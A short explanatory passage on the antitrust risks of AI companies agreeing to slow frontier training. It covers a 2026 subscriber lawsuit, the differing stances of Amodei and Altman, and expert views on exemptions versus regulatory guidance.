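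On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because people can favour a slowdown without having agreed with each other to carry one out. But a signed agreement to delay training would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

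Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Their positions are compatible, because the companies can accept assessors and share methods for containing models under existing antitrust law, but an agreement on how fast to train is closer to what the law forbids. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because the leading companies could use it to protect themselves from newcomers. With guidance, companies would know which agreements regulators would leave alone, but private customers could still sue. A law that set the same conditions for every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to make agreements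 with one another.
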